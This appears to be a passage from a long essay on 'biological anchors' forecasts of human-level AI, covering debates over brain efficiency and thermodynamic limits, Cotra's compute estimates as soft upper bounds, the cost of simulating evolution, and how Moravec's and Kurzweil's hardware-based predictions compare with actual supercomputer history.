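One of his reasons is that neurons are slow. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can take only about a hundred steps in sequence to recognize something at a glance, and it makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can take billions of steps in sequence every second. It can do the work of a thousand slow processors by taking their steps in turn, but adding slow processors can't speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before.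 Yudkowsky concludes that some tasks must take far less computing power on a chip than in a brain, but not the reverse.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, gives an example of how speed can save memory. A programmer who has to compute the sine of a number in two clock cycles must store a giant table of answers, but with two hundred cycles the programmer can write a short calculation that uses hardly any memory. A brain may have to rely on something like these tables because it doesn't have time for the calculation.

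Byrnes was responding to Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), which defends the brain's design. Cannell replies that a purely serial computer uses much of its time and energy fetching data from memory, and that the problem gets worse as the machine grows. He calculates that a serial computer ten centimetres across could perform only a few billion operations a second on tasks that need constant access to memory. A parallel computer of the same size could in theory perform up to sixteen orders of magnitude more. This is a good reason to expect a large AI to run mostly in parallel, as today's systems do. It doesn't rule out Byrnes's suggestion that attaching a small, fast serial processor to a parallel one might save a lot of work.

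### The thermodynamic limit

Yudkowsky's other argument is about energy. Physics sets a minimum cost for erasing one bit of information, known as the Landauer limit:

E = kT ln 2

Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 joules of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Yudkowsky says that the brain's computation is about 500,000 times less efficient than this limit allows, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes after every pulse. He contrasts this with ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the molecule cells use as fuel. It may be almost perfectly efficient, but evolution has had more than 1.5 billion years to work on it. General intelligence is very recent, so he expects its software to be well below 1% of the possible efficiency.

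Cannell argues that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the practical limit for its size. He says that a bit at the Landauer minimum energy is unreliable, and that a reliable one takes about fifty times more energy. He thinks the more precise synapses do something like an eight-bit multiplication with an analogue signal, which takes about 100,000 charged particles. He estimates that the brain needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt for its synapses and about the same for its wiring, and that it uses about ten watts in all. He also thinks the brain is slow because running faster takes more energy. A brain that ran at the speed of a computer chip would give off ten megawatts and get hotter than the surface of the sun.

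*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) replies that these limits come from engineering, not physics. A machine can recover some of the energy it uses to store a bit. A digital circuit could in principle do an eight-bit multiplication with less than 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's analogue estimate is about 6,000. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any energy. Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which don't recover the energy, and agreed that he should say so more carefully.

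A small prize contest in 2023 drew more than a hundred comments on Cannell's physics. One winner calculated that the losses in an ordinary type of coaxial cable are lower than Cannell's supposed minimum for wires. The organizer, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, reports in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that he became much more sceptical of them. He thought the model of wires was probably invalid, though he still found much of the discussion of design trade-offs sensible. So Yudkowsky seems to be right that the brain is far from the ultimate physical limit. Cannell's claim that the brain compares well with the machines people know how to build is more plausible.

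### Energy and algorithms

Even a complete victory for Cannell on the physics would leave the main question open. The energy a task takes is the product of two things:

energy = operations the method needs × energy per operation

Thermodynamics is about the energy used per operation, but forecasting AI's computing needs requires knowing the number of operations, which depends on the algorithms. A brain could use almost no energy per operation and still do a million times more operations than necessary.

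Yudkowsky gives the example of adding 16,986 and 11,398. If a person takes five seconds to do this, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s has done the equivalent of 5 × 10^15 operations, while a chip needs one operation. But the brain is also handling vision, breathing and balance during that time, and it did not evolve to do sums. Doing the sum also hardly changes how much energy the brain uses. The neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues estimated that the brain uses only 5% more energy on demanding tasks than at rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025).

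A commenter on the prize contest explained why a computer's operations are hard to compare with those at synapses. A computer's FLOP/s rating measures how many pairs of numbers it can multiply or add each second, but a count of operations at synapses doesn't measure how much of any such task a brain can do. Carlsmith avoids this problem by asking only how much computation would be enough to imitate the brain's mechanisms.

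The evidence on the brain's algorithms is mixed. Cannell points out that AlphaZero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself, reached champion level after about 40,000 games. He estimates that a human professional plays about as many over ten years of training. AlphaZero also examined at least ten times as many imagined positions per move as a human does, so people seem to learn more from each position. That is some evidence that evolution found a good learning algorithm, at least for a machine that has to think slowly. But Cannell's analysis leaves out the methods people learn, such as ways of doing science. He believes the brain's software is reasonably efficient too, but admits his argument for this is "softer and less quantitative".

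Byrnes is more optimistic about how far engineers could reduce the requirement. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he supposes that people already know how to build an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann and have spent a few years making it more efficient. He gives a 75% chance that it would then run on a single high-end gaming graphics card. He calls 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly what such a card can do, "a very conservative upper bound". A commenter objected that the card reaches that speed only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers, whereas most of the brain's synapses are silent at any moment. Memory may also be a problem. Cannell thinks one graphics chip from 2021 could do a brain's calculations as fast as the brain does, but that storing all the connections would take about a thousand chips.

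Byrnes's estimate is for running an AI whose design is already known, not for training the first one. It is compatible with Yudkowsky's view that knowledge can bring the requirement below the brain's level, and it supports the hardware side's belief that a brain's worth of computation is enough. Yudkowsky and the hardware side can agree on both points and still disagree about how long it will take to find the design.

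Energy still matters to the forecasts because it limits how much computation a brain could be doing and affects how fast hardware can improve. At the Landauer limit, the brain's 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Cannell thinks that conventional chips have only one or two orders of magnitude of energy efficiency left to gain, so further growth in computation would increasingly have to come from spending. But electricity is cheap. He estimates that a brain-sized AI would use about a kilowatt, a hundred times what he allows for the brain, and that power and cooling would cost about $2,000 a year.

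## The case for anchors as bounds rather than dates

Someone can think a brain's worth of computation is enough for human-level AI and still expect its builders to use a different amount. Karnofsky's defence of Cotra's report depends on this distinction. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he concedes a lot to her model's critics and defends it only as a guide to when people will have enough computation.

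Cotra's model is built as if someone will train one enormous network by blind trial and error on very long tasks, and Karnofsky thinks AI will almost certainly not arrive that way. He expects narrow systems to prove useful first, attract money and data, and take on broader work over time, until some combination of them can automate enough of science to transform the world. He also accepts that computation probably isn't the only major obstacle, and that AI could come much earlier or later for reasons the model leaves out. Unlike a climate model, which is meant to include each major factor that could raise or lower the temperature, Cotra's model omits factors that are almost certain to matter, so Karnofsky doesn't use it to pick the most likely year.

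### The inequality

The argument comes from a passage of Cotra's report that Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Cotra described one expensive way to build transformative AI, by training a very large network with contemporary methods. She argued that by the time people can afford this, somebody will plausibly have succeeded by "that route or any cheaper route". The cheaper route could use a completely different kind of AI. Finding such a route would make transformative AI arrive sooner, so the possibility is no reason to think her date too early.

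Let W mean that the expensive route works, A that somebody can afford it by year t, and D that the data and other inputs are ready by year t. Then

P(AI by year t) ≥ P(W) × P(A given W) × P(D given W and A)

The right-hand side is the probability that all three conditions hold. The argument rests on the assumption that somebody builds the AI if they do, so "afford" has to include being willing and allowed to spend the money and having time to finish. The left-hand side can be larger because AI might also arrive in some other way when one of the conditions fails. The product is therefore a lower bound on the probability of AI by year t, which gives a soft upper bound on the date.

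The table works this out for 2060 with invented numbers.

| Forecaster | Route works | Affordable by 2060, if it works | Inputs ready, if both hold | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic about all three | 80% | 75% | 80% | 48% |
| Doubts the route | 30% | 75% | 80% | 18% |
| Doubts the data | 80% | 75% | 40% | 24% |
| Doubts both | 30% | 75% | 40% | 9% |

The forecaster in the first row should put the chance of AI by 2060 at 48% or more. Suppose this person also sees a 30% chance that AI arrives some other way if the expensive route isn't ready. The total is then 48% plus 30% of the remaining 52%, or about 64%. The forecaster in the last row has a floor of only 9%, but could consistently believe that AI is 90% likely by 2060 for reasons unrelated to brains.

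Cotra's model estimates only the first two factors. She described her estimate as the probability that some project could get the computation needed to train a transformative model by contemporary methods, rather than the probability of transformative AI. She noted that a more precise answer would be somewhat lower, because datasets and training environments might not be ready in time. Her figure of almost 80% by 2100 must therefore be multiplied by the third factor to give a floor. If that factor is about five in six, the floor is about two in three, the same as Karnofsky's own probability for 2100. He didn't derive his estimate this way, but the comparison gives some idea of how much trouble with data it could allow for.

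### Whether the route works at any scale

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the OpenPhil character asks whether its calculation is at least a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky answers that this assumes the design can produce human intelligence, an assumption he calls "tentative but probably false". He suspects that a brain-sized version of GPT-3 would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level.

This objection rightly targets the first factor, the probability that the route works. Cheaper computation raises only the second factor, and the product of the two probabilities can't exceed either one. If the route has a 10% chance of working, the floor stays at or below 10% even when computation is free.

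Karnofsky doesn't think the exact GPT design would be enough either. He thinks that something fairly close to it is a strong contender, and that a huge amount of computation, together with decades of new ideas and training environments, gives a soft upper bound on the date. He calls a slightly modified version of the claim Yudkowsky rejects "tentative and probably true". Cotra had gone further, assuming for each of her anchors that many unknown routes were about as difficult and that the one she wrote down was only an illustration.

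Broadening the claim makes it more likely to be true, but it also makes the bound depend more on new insights. If the route requires decades of new ideas, those ideas must arrive in time too, and Yudkowsky says nobody can forecast when they will. Karnofsky answers partly by pointing to the length of time involved. In his essay on bounding, he notes that the forty years to 2060 are about as long as the time since the Apple IIe, and that the eighty years to 2100 are longer than the history of programmable digital computers. People who had plenty of computation for that long would have strong incentives to remove any other obstacles. This is reasonable, but it is a judgment about research and relies very little on biology.

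As Shimi granted, a detailed enough rerun of evolution would produce human-level intelligence, so at least one very crude kind of search works at some scale. Someone who doubts that neural networks will ever reach that level can still use the evolution anchor as an upper bound on the computing power required, provided the anchor includes everything evolution needed.

### The cost of simulating a world

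Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP covers only the activity of nervous systems. Nuño Sempere, who writes about forecasting, objected that a computer rerunning evolution would have to simulate the animals' environment as well as their brains. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out to measure the extra computation this would require and ended up comparing several critics' estimates.

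| What the calculation includes | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Nervous systems only, as in Cotra's report | 10^41 |
| Nervous systems, plus one computer running the game Minecraft for a billion years | 10^41, of which the game is 5 × 10^27 |
| Nervous systems, plus one computer running an atmospheric simulation for a billion years | 10^41, of which the atmosphere is 4 × 10^29 |
| All the information processing that sunlight could have powered on Earth | 10^45 |
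| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10^60 |

Sempere suggested Minecraft and the atmospheric simulation as reference points. Either would add a negligible amount to the total, but in both cases one machine would simulate the environment for all 10^21 animals. If each animal needed as much computation as a game of Minecraft, about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

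Suppose programmers choose a budget in between, and use as much computing power for the world as for the brains, which only doubles the total. The world would then get 10^25 FLOP/s, or about 2 × 10^10 for each square metre of the Earth's surface, enough for a Minecraft-sized computer on every 25 square metres. That looks generous for animals as large as people, but Cotra's typical animal is a tiny worm, and each square metre would hold about two million of them. Each worm's share of the world would get only 10^4 FLOP/s, the same as its nervous system. So the bound holds up well only if the worms can live in a very crude world rather than a realistic one.

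The largest estimate comes from a blogger called Meandering Moose, who reasoned that evolution acts on DNA, so a safe upper bound should simulate molecules. The blogger assumes 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and allows one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt think one operation is far too few, because atoms interact, and they see no basis for the factor of a million. They also doubt that every atom in a human body mattered to the evolution of intelligence.

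Ege Erdil, another critic they discuss, made an estimate that didn't depend on the details of animals. He treated the Earth as a computer that runs on about 4 × 10^24 joules a year and calculated how many bits it could erase at the Landauer limit. He then reduced the result by about eleven orders of magnitude, because real systems are much less efficient and most of the energy does nothing for evolution. This left 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt repeated the calculation with the energy efficiency of a real brain and then of a whole human body, and got 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40, slightly below Cotra's figure. These results give some support to her count of neural activity. They don't resolve Sempere's objection, because, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out, simulating a physical process may take more energy than the process itself did.

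Two other objections also raise the figure. Jennifer Lin argued that a rerun of evolution would need bodies to connect the brains to the world, and a way to search the enormous range of brain designs that evolution could explore. She thought virtual reality was already good enough to build that world, but that running it might take a large share of the computation. The second objection is that observers can only study how long intelligence took to evolve on a planet where it did evolve, so Earth may have been lucky and an ordinary planet might need many more attempts. Erdil put the correction at up to six orders of magnitude, or possibly none if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared in the last ten million years.

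There are also reasons to expect a rerun of evolution to need less computation than the original. Cotra pointed out that population sizes in nature weren't set to save computation, and that engineers could test directly for the behaviour they wanted, whereas survival is a noisy sign of it. Programs that played video games in 2020 used roughly as much computation as the games did, so she expected simulating the environment to take no more computation than running the AI.

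The objection matters a lot to anyone who relies on the evolution anchor alone as a ceiling, but little to Cotra's combined forecast. With the halving times of two and a half years used earlier for both hardware and algorithms, the cost of a fixed task falls tenfold about every four years. Moving the anchor from 10^41 to 10^45 would then delay it by about seventeen years, and moving it to 10^60 would delay it by nearly eighty. These delays would double if better learning algorithms did not reduce the computing needed for the simulated world. But the anchor has only 10% of the weight in the combined forecast and implied about a 50% chance this century, so removing that chance entirely would lower the combined forecast for 2100 by about five percentage points.

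Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours trying to work out the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, and then gave up. They decided that such an estimate would defeat the purpose of the anchor by replacing a count of what evolution actually used with a guess about what might have been enough. This seems right to methodical sceptics and defenders alike, because a rerun of evolution that copies everything is almost sure to work but may need far too much computing power, and a smaller one works only if its designers know what they can leave out.

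### Data and training environments

A project with enough computation still needs data to train on. In the comments on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, a researcher who had worked on tests for language models called this the weakest part of Cotra's analysis. The researcher thought GPT-3's developers were lucky because people had already written an enormous amount of text and predicting the next word was an obvious way to use it. But in the researcher's view, nobody knew whether the text contained enough information to teach a model physics, for example, and nobody had a good way to check whether the model was learning any. The researcher saw almost no progress on this problem over the previous ten years and wanted Cotra to analyse it as carefully as she had analysed computation.

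Kokotajlo replied that money can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on computation for one training run could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to build training environments and collect examples. He added that people become intelligent without much data. The researcher answered that a baby starts with a brain that evolution has already optimized, whereas a newly created network wouldn't be able to make use of a lifetime of experience.

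Kokotajlo also thought that Cotra had already allowed for the problem, because about half of the 10% she had reserved for requirements above the evolution anchor covered a severe shortage of data or environments. Anyone who wanted 25% could enter it in her spreadsheet, though changing the forecast this way would not establish the right number.

Karnofsky agreed with the researcher on most of the details. He called the problem one of the most compelling objections to the report and thought it stronger than the points Yudkowsky had focused on. He was also unconvinced by Kokotajlo's suggestion that AI needs to master only one of many possible transformative tasks. He asked why transformative events have been so rare if there are five or more independent ways to transform the world.

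He kept his dates anyway, because he expected money and talent to move to data if computation became plentiful and data became the obstacle. The internet keeps growing, companies can design products that collect useful data, and AI can help to find and clean it. Much scientific and engineering work already leaves a digital record. He also guessed that AIs could learn a great deal by competing with one another, since he thinks the human environment was demanding mostly because people competed with each other.

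These replies depend on having decades, so they support a floor for 2060 or 2100 much better than one for 2036. Karnofsky himself says that fifteen years might not be enough to assemble the right data and environments. Models trained largely on text have since learned a great deal of physics. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's later review, concludes that the report's assumptions have held up in most cases where people challenged them at the time.

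### Too high, or irrelevant?

Yudkowsky gives the OpenPhil character a good argument against his own position. He has said both that Cotra's dates are predictably too late and that her calculation is worthless, and OpenPhil argues that he can't hold both views. If something like her route would work with about as much computing power as she estimates, and new discoveries will predictably reduce that amount, then her estimate is too high but still informative as a soft upper bound. If the route might not work, or might need far more computing power, her estimate isn't a bound, but he also can't call it predictably too high.

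Yudkowsky admits that "there's some justice to that" and revises his position. He now claims that the biological estimate, taken on its own terms, gives very little information about when AI will arrive. Separately, he says his own model of the world leads him to expect AI sooner than Cotra does.

The revised position is consistent. If someone draws a slip of paper with the year 2300 on it from a hat, I can think 2300 is too late without having learned anything from the slip, because my reasons come from elsewhere. Similarly, Yudkowsky can expect AI before 2050 without treating the calculation that produced 2050 as evidence.

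The concession weakens his argument that knowledge accumulates, so the computing power required by the most efficient known way to build an AI can only fall. That argument shows Cotra's figure is too high only if her figure is the computing power that a working method would need. He has denied that it is, so he needs other grounds for his earlier dates, and in the dialogue he declines to give a median year or to set out the model behind it.

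OpenPhil's dilemma isn't conclusive either. A measurement can be useful even if nobody knows which way it errs, as with a thermometer that sometimes reads two degrees too high and sometimes two degrees too low. Cotra's figure could be informative in that way without being a bound. "Too high" is also ambiguous. Yudkowsky told his Moravec character that a brain's computation was an overestimate of the least that human-level AI could ever need, and also that it was useless for timing. Both can be true, because people who don't yet know how to build an efficient AI may need far more than the minimum, so a figure can be above the eventual requirement but still below what they would need this year.

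### Cotra's own reading of her estimate

The bounding defence is complicated by the fact that Cotra did not present her results only as a bound. She said that if her analysis was correct, its probabilities should be underestimates, because it covered only one of many routes. Some of her technical advisers agreed. But she thought several distortions pushed her probabilities up, and concluded that the best reading was "a rough central estimate", neither especially cautious nor especially aggressive.

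She also expected the direction of the error to change over time. She thought the model's probability was too high for a year as early as 2025, since a few years are not long enough to prepare data, test systems and satisfy regulators. For a year like 2075 she thought it was too low, because by then people would probably have found an entirely different route. By her account, the curve is a sound lower bound on the probability late in the century, but not in the early years of the forecast. It is about right somewhere in between, and the median of 2050 falls where the direction of the error is least clear.

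Karnofsky explains the two descriptions by saying that Cotra saw her median as structurally too cautious and then adjusted in the other direction, partly because a claim this dramatic carries a burden of proof. That is a fair account of her reasoning, but it means the published median combines a bound with a correction to it, and readers can't recover the bound from the headline date.

Her alternative settings are more useful for this purpose. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her conservative assumptions gave a 2% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 60% by 2100, with a median of 2090. Her best guesses gave 18% and 80%, and her aggressive assumptions gave 45% and 90%, with a median of 2040. Someone who wants an upper bound that a sceptic could accept should start from the conservative assumptions. They still make transformative AI more likely than not this century,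 before any allowance for data, but give little reason to expect it by 2060.

Karnofsky's own conclusions in the bounding essay go beyond a floor.

| By the end of | His probability of transformative AI | Range he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

The inequality can support only the lower end of each range, so it gives no reason to object to someone who says 80% by 2036. Karnofsky set the upper ends where he did because every case he had heard for such an early date needed several uncertain things to go right, and because he saw no particular reason to expect a completely new method within fifteen years. He also lowers his numbers to account for the burden of proof. He would normally give 60 to 65% to an outcome if its failure would mildly surprise him, but for 2060 he says 50%. In his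 reply to Yudkowsky, he acknowledges that people who expect AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology will find no argument in Cotra's report for changing their minds.

If human-level AI arrives early, that would count against Cotra's median as a central estimate but would be compatible with an upper bound. Alexander's review calls a date centred on the 2050s no longer plausible and says current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

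### What would count against the bound

An upper bound fails if people reach it and don't get the result. Suppose a well-funded project with competent researchers and suitable data trains a network with as much computation as one of the anchors requires, and the network is nowhere near transformative. That would be evidence against the route, but because the bound is soft, one failure would lower its probability without refuting it.

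Suppose, again with invented numbers and ignoring all other routes, that the route has an 80% chance of working, and that if it works, there is a 75% chance that somebody will succeed within ten years of being able to afford it. If those ten years pass without success, the probability that the route works falls from 80% to 50%, because the two remaining possibilities, that it works but needs longer and that it never works, each started with a 20% chance. Another decade of failure would lower it further.

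Cotra stated her requirements for the algorithms of 2020, so the test has to use a later project's effective compute, which is its physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since then. If nobody can measure that gain well, a defender of the bound can always say that the project hasn't reached the anchor yet. To make the bound testable, its defenders would have to agree beforehand on how to measure the gain and what counts as suitable data.

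Success is harder to interpret. If transformative AI arrives using less effective compute than the anchor, the anchor was a correct upper bound on the compute required. But a bound of 10^100 FLOP would also have been correct. And if the AI came from a wholly different method, its arrival would be almost no evidence about whether Cotra's route would have worked.

The more useful evidence comes earlier, from how large networks respond as developers add computation and suitable data. If they keep improving, including on tasks where feedback takes days or months, the route becomes more likely to work. If they level off well below the anchors even with plenty of good data, Yudkowsky's doubt about the route is right. If they level off only where good data runs out, the third factor in the inequality is the problem, and the first may be fine.

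## Computers that reached the brain's estimated speed without human-level AI

Forecasters have compared computers with brains since the 1970s, and some of their predicted dates for human-level AI have passed. Yudkowsky considers this record a reason to distrust the method. In his dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the Moravec character predicts human-level AI for about 2010, when supercomputers would reach the brain's estimated speed. Supercomputers reached that speed several years earlier, but human-level AI did not follow. The real Moravec made a different forecast, which failed less badly.

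### From a retina to a brain

In the 1970s Moravec was trying to make a robot see, using a Stanford computer that ran at just under 1 MIPS (a million instructions a second). John McCarthy, who had founded the laboratory there, thought that such computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and that researchers lacked only the theory. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls McCarthy joking that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec's work on vision led him to disagree. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, says the computer needed seconds just to touch every point in an image and hours to match the views from two eyes. Human vision does far more than that every tenth of a second.

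Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, compared computers with the brain in two ways. He estimated that human vision applies 10,000 simple operations a second to million-point images. The Stanford computer took 160 seconds to apply one, so matching human vision would take 1.6 million such computers. He also assumed that the brain's 40 billion neurons could each switch on or off a thousand times a second, which also put the brain about a million times ahead. A million of these computers would perform about 10^12 instructions a second.

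For *Mind Children* (1988) he started again from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and robot vision programs do some of the same work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the method. The retina reports edges and movement at a million points, about ten times a second, and a well-written program needs about a hundred instructions for each report:

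10^6 points × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

He then multiplied by the size of the brain relative to the retina. In 1988 he compared numbers of neurons, which gave a factor of about 10,000 and a total of 10^13. In 1998 he compared volumes instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. That gave a factor of 100,000 and a total of 10^14.

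The journal that published the 1998 paper also printed a debate about it. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) questioned the link between hardware and progress. Anders Sandberg, who worked on computer models of the brain, questioned using the retina to estimate the brain's computing power. He pointed out that the retina is a flat, highly specialized sheet, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computing. He also thought Moravec should have kept to counting neurons, since the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's total might be ten or a hundred times too low, but he had the direction wrong, because multiplying by a smaller number gives a lower total.

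Sandberg's separate estimate was higher. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of neurons and assumed that each connects to 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links. At 100 signals per second per link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10^16 instructions per second.

Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, because evolution can use the same material for one large neuron or several small ones. He admitted that the retina might be untypical. It has to be thin and transparent, which may have led evolution to pack more computing into it than into the rest of the brain, or may have made it worse at computing. He didn't think Sandberg's count of signals was very useful, because a system can do a lot of internal switching to produce a simple result.

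Moravec also checked his figure against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions to examine each one, so Deep Blue's speed was equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, but he gave no independent reason for that fraction, and almost any other would have seemed plausible too. He also said that people do general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction a second. The brain's equivalent speed therefore depends enormously on the task, and Moravec's figure applies to what brains do best, such as seeing.

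Even so, both of Moravec's retina-based totals lie within the range of 10^13 to 10^17 that Carlsmith later considered. If the forecasts failed, it was probably not because he had badly misjudged the brain's speed.

### What the forecasters predicted

Moravec's early forecasts were too optimistic. In 1978 he expected that in ten years a million dollars would buy enough linked processors for human equivalence. By the end of the 1970s he thought human equivalence would take about twenty years, given as much effort as the nuclear weapons laboratories had put in.

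Moravec's *Mind Children* projected that, if the trend continued, supercomputers costing $10 million would reach 10^13 operations a second before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 would do so by 2030. Yudkowsky takes the first of these dates as the forecast for human-level AI, but Moravec placed "human equivalence" forty years ahead, around 2028, and expected machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years. His later writings also put human-level AI well after 2010. *The Universal Robot*, a conference paper from a few years later, dates robots with humanlike reasoning to 2030–2040, and *Rise of the Robots* predicts that they will start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

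In the 1998 paper, he calculated that the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power and would pass it within a decade. He didn't expect anyone to use them to build human-level AI, because he saw no reason to tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial human when there were already millions of inexpensive real ones. He thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected before 2030.

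Yudkowsky is therefore wrong about the date, but he has a better case that the forecast kept moving later. The predicted date was ten years away in 1978, forty years away in 1988, and still forty years away in the 1998 preface. Platt's law is a joke about this kind of drift. Moravec explained that the estimated difficulty had risen slightly and that faster growth in computing had partly offset the increase.

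Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. In 2001 he predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2023. He expected the software to take longer, and gave 2029 as the date for a machine that could pass as human in conversation.

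Kurzweil then extended the hardware trend to 2049, when $1,000 would buy ten billion brains' worth of computing. At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked him why the trend would continue unchanged for decades after AI had matched people, since fast AIs could spend thousands of subjective years designing better chips. Kurzweil answered that the AIs' research was what would keep the trend on track. Yudkowsky thought this treated the graph of the trend as the cause of the progress it recorded. Yudkowsky's objection is good, but it concerns what happens after human-level AI arrives rather than when it arrives.

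Yudkowsky counts himself among those who failed. In 1999, as a teenager, he called 2020 the most realistic estimate of when an AI would be able to improve itself far beyond human ability.

### The machines people built

The TOP500 list has ranked supercomputers since 1993 by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations. The table shows when the leading machine on the list first passed each estimate of the brain's speed.

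| Estimate | Operations per second | First machine above it | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | 10^12 | ASCI Red, United States | 1997 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | Earth Simulator, Japan | 2002 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Blue Gene/L, United States | 2005 |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10^15 | Roadrunner, United States | 2008 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | Tianhe-2, China | 2013 |
| Carlsmith, high figure | 10^17 | Summit, United States | 2018 |

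Moravec estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. A footnote in Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* says that supercomputers reached this speed in 2008, and Alexander repeats the date in *Biological Anchors*, but the record had passed 10^15 by then. Moravec wrote in 2004 that several machines could already do more than 10^13, and that Virginia Tech had built one from 1,100 Apple computers for about $6 million. He had expected a $10 million supercomputer with that speed before 2010, so his hardware forecast was too cautious.

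Yudkowsky also converts two figures into pods of Google's TPU v4, a chip designed for AI. Google rates each chip at 2.75 × 10^14 operations a second and puts 4,096 of them in a pod, so a pod can do about 1.1 × 10^18 operations a second. His conversion of 10^19 into ten pods is about right, but he equates Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 with two pods, which is about a hundred times too much. About 73 chips would be enough.

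Cheap computers took longer to reach the brain's estimated speed. At the end of 2020 Nvidia introduced a $399 graphics card rated at 1.6 × 10^13 operations a second, which left about $600 of a $1,000 budget for the rest of the computer. This met Moravec's 1988 projection for personal computers about ten years early. Kurzweil's forecast was too high. Nvidia's fastest consumer card in early 2023 listed at $1,599 and could do about 8 × 10^13 operations a second in ordinary arithmetic, or four times as many at lower precision. At that price, $1,000 bought between 1/400 and 1/100 of the speed Kurzweil had predicted.

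These comparisons are rough because Moravec counted instructions in ordinary programs, while chip makers advertise the highest rate their hardware can reach on suitable arithmetic. In the 1998 debate, he described trying to run his robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. The processors spent so long passing data to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop computer. But a tenfold error in either direction would move the dates in the table by only a few years.

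### Why parity didn't bring human-level AI

If Moravec's 1988 estimate of the brain's computing power was too low, that could explain a delay of some years. Raising it a hundredfold moves the date when computers match the brain's computing power only from 2002 to 2008, and raising it ten-thousandfold moves the date to 2018. To explain why human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2020, the true figure would have to be above Carlsmith's high estimate, which is possible but unlikely.

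The computation needed for training better explains why these computers did not produce human-level AI. In 2002 the Earth Simulator could have run a program that needed 10^13 operations a second, but training it would have taken about 900 years if that required 10^24 operations, the simplest estimate for a human childhood. Alexander gives the real example of GPT-3, which he says would have taken tens or hundreds of years to train on the kind of computer that can run it.

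Moravec did consider training. His 1998 paper describes text and speech programs that had learned from examples over months or years, and he expected robot makers to train their software on factory computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside the robots. A thousand times 10^14 operations a second is 10^17, and a machine that fast would get through a childhood's computation in four months. But Alexander calculates that it would need 300,000 years to perform 10^30 operations, the lower of the figures usually quoted for training a brain-sized neural network. Moravec was right to expect training to need a more powerful computer, but if Cotra's networks are the right comparison, his factor of a thousand was far too small.

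Yudkowsky doesn't accept this defense of the method. When his OpenPhil character calls Moravec's figure an obvious underestimate, Yudkowsky replies that it seems obvious only to people who grew up with deep learning. He has a point about the size of the correction, since estimating it takes experience with neural networks that nobody had in 1988. But by 1998 it was clear that some correction was needed, and the arithmetic for the Earth Simulator doesn't assume that deep learning is the final method. Any approach that had to learn as much as a child does, with about as much computation, would have been impractical in 2002.

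Few AI researchers could use the fastest machines. According to Moravec, the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. AI laboratories started with some of the largest machines of their day, then moved to cheaper ones as funding fell and the number of research groups grew. From 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs began to read print and recognize speech.

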